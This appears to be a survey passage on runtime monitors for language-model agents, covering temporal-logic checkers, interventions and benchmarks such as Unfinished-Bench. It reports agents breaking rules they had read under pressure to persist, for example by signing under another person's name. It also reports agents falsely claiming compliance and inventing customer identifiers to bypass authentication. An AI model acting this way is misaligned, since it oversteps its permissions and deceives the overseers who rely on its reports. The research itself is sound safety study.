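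Tool calls are easy to label because their names and arguments are explicit. Messages are harder, and many developers ask a language model whether a whole conversation followed the rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) instead uses a language model to label single facts at each step, such as "the agent took the knife", and a monitor to apply the temporal rule to those labels. At each step, the monitor uses progression, the rewriting method described earlier, to update a formula for what remains to be done.

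They compared the two approaches on records of agents in three simulated environments, where the agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal in a text game, or carried out school science tasks. One of the truck rules requires package 2 to arrive before package 1. Even when a small model supplied the labels, the monitor detected violations more reliably than the strongest language models that judged the whole rule themselves. The six models tested labelled with 77–79% accuracy in the truck environment, 87–99% in cooking and 98–99% in science.

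The judges probably struggled most with tracking events over time. Their performance didn't reliably improve when Alamdari and colleagues gave them the correct label for every fact at every step. A second experiment tested temporal reasoning alone, using random lists of coloured shapes and animals in which the facts were obvious. The judges had to decide whether event B occurred at some step after event A. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this rule well, but their accuracy also fell on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Adding more rules or more facts per step also made the task harder, and rewording the rules didn't reliably help.

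The distance between events doesn't affect a monitor, because it only has to track whether, for example, an invoice is still unpaid. But a language model has to find both events in a long text and work out how they are related.

The evidence from the three environments has two weaknesses. Alamdari and colleagues obtained the correct verdicts from the same monitor using hand-coded labels, which favors their method wherever a judge would reasonably count violations differently. They also audited with models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much weaker than the best current models, so the performance gap may now be smaller. The experiment with random lists avoids the first problem because each list clearly satisfies or breaks its rule.

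The same monitor can also prevent violations. At each step, Alamdari and colleagues sample possible continuations and estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, they use one of three interventions:

- **Resampling:** generate five responses and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminder:** add the unfinished part of the rule to the prompt, in ordinary language.
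- **Substitution:** take the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but none to do the task.

In 40 runs per method, every model in every environment broke fewer rules with at least one of these interventions. Alamdari and colleagues found no significant overall drop in the cumulative reward agents earned from their tasks. However, a small loss could easily go undetected in 40 runs, and no single intervention was best everywhere, so a designer would have to test them on the actual task.

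### Breaking rules after reading them

The agents in these studies sometimes had no way to know a rule. For example, Yu's checker enforces a policy that the agent must infer from its training. But telling an agent the rule is often not enough. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with office tasks that the agent can complete only by breaking a rule. It gave 12 open models 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations. In one, the agent has to release a research grant payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The best allowed outcome is to do part of the work, stop and report the problem.

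In one version of each scenario, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task refers to. Lee and colleagues ran both versions with and without pressure to persist. The pressure consisted of instructions to keep going until the task was done and up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped early. The table shows the average share of runs in which agents broke the rule:

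| Where the rule appears | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents broke rules far more often when the rules came from a document. Pressure to persist increased violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position. Under pressure, violation rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

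The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. When agents under pressure violated document rules, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool in 98.3% of cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine a sample of 98 such violations, and in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The most common justification was that the user wanted the task done.

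In the grant scenario, Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign under another person's name, which the tool rejected. It then stopped and reported that a signature was missing. After the second reminder, it noted that an exception procedure was only for payments the bank had returned, and used that procedure anyway. When the user had stated the same rule in the request, the model followed it through all six reminders.

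The agents broke rules under pressure even without automatic reminders. Half of the 439 violations that occurred only under pressure happened before the first reminder, when the agent had seen only the instructions to keep going. Developers often include such instructions in real products to stop agents from giving up too soon, and they may be making agents less compliant without measuring how much.

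The agents' own reports are not a reliable way to detect violations. In the sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, agents falsely claimed in 60 final reports that they had followed the rule. They disclosed the violation in only 67, and in most of these they also tried to justify it. Lee and colleagues detected violations by running a program on the tool logs and the final state of the system. A similar check before each tool call could stop many violations, but someone would first have to turn the rule in the document into a condition on tool calls. The study tested only open models in a single agent framework, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

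### Wrong labels and shared checkers

A false label from a language model can make a monitor's output wrong, just as a sensor error can. Alamdari and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the monitor after each violation, so one false label doesn't cause the rest of the record to be marked as a violation. But restarting also erases what the monitor has stored about earlier events. If an agent breaks the rule "load this package at most once" by loading it a second time, the monitor would then count a third loading as the first.

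Even a precise label may not capture what the designer meant. In the Python project experiment, Elkoussy and Perez's rule checked whether a file name appeared in a tool result. They compared it with a language model that judged whether the tool results supported what each answer said about the file. The two agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but mostly because both rejected most of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

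As in the driving study, the same checker both trains and grades Yu's agent. The checker allows payments to someone already in the account's history, even if a planted instruction prompted them, so those payments don't count among the 10.3% of runs that break a rule. Independent measures partly compensate for such gaps. A separate program counts successful attacks on Yu's agent, which fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. This measure isn't fully independent, because Yu wrote some of the policies knowing which attacks were planned. In the AgentLTL experiment, answers became more accurate as well as more compliant.

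### Can a program translate the rules?

Some instructions are hard to express as rules. A formula can easily express the order in "always greet the customer warmly before anything else", but someone still has to define what counts as warm in the labelling function.

Writing formulas takes expertise, so developers may want a language model to do it. Dantas and colleagues describe a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated planning tasks into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. These figures concern older models and planning tasks, so they don't measure how well a current model would translate a rule about tool calls. Mistranslation remains a risk, because a monitor can report full compliance with a formula that doesn't mean what the designer intended.

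The survey describes two remedies, though neither guarantees a correct formula. The translator can ask the user about ambiguous wording, or it can split a long requirement into simpler parts. Yu also suggests running the checker on the untrained agent's records and looking for refusals of actions the user had requested, which needs no expertise in logic. For Yu's own checker, this test turned up three rules that refused legitimate actions in five tasks. The opposite error, a formula that allows something it should forbid, would need a different test.

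### When blocking unsafe calls isn't enough

When a monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent may try another forbidden one. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. They call this loss in task completion the "verifier tax". Blocked agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication, and many got stuck in a loop of failed attempts. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from a single study of two open models.

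Agent-C, another system in the survey, checks each call while the model is still generating it and steers the model to one that follows the rules, instead of simply refusing. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcing rules therefore doesn't inevitably cause the loss seen in the other study, although the evidence for Agent-C also comes from only a few kinds of task. Agent-C still can't complete a task if every way of doing it breaks a rule, as in the Unfinished-Bench scenarios.
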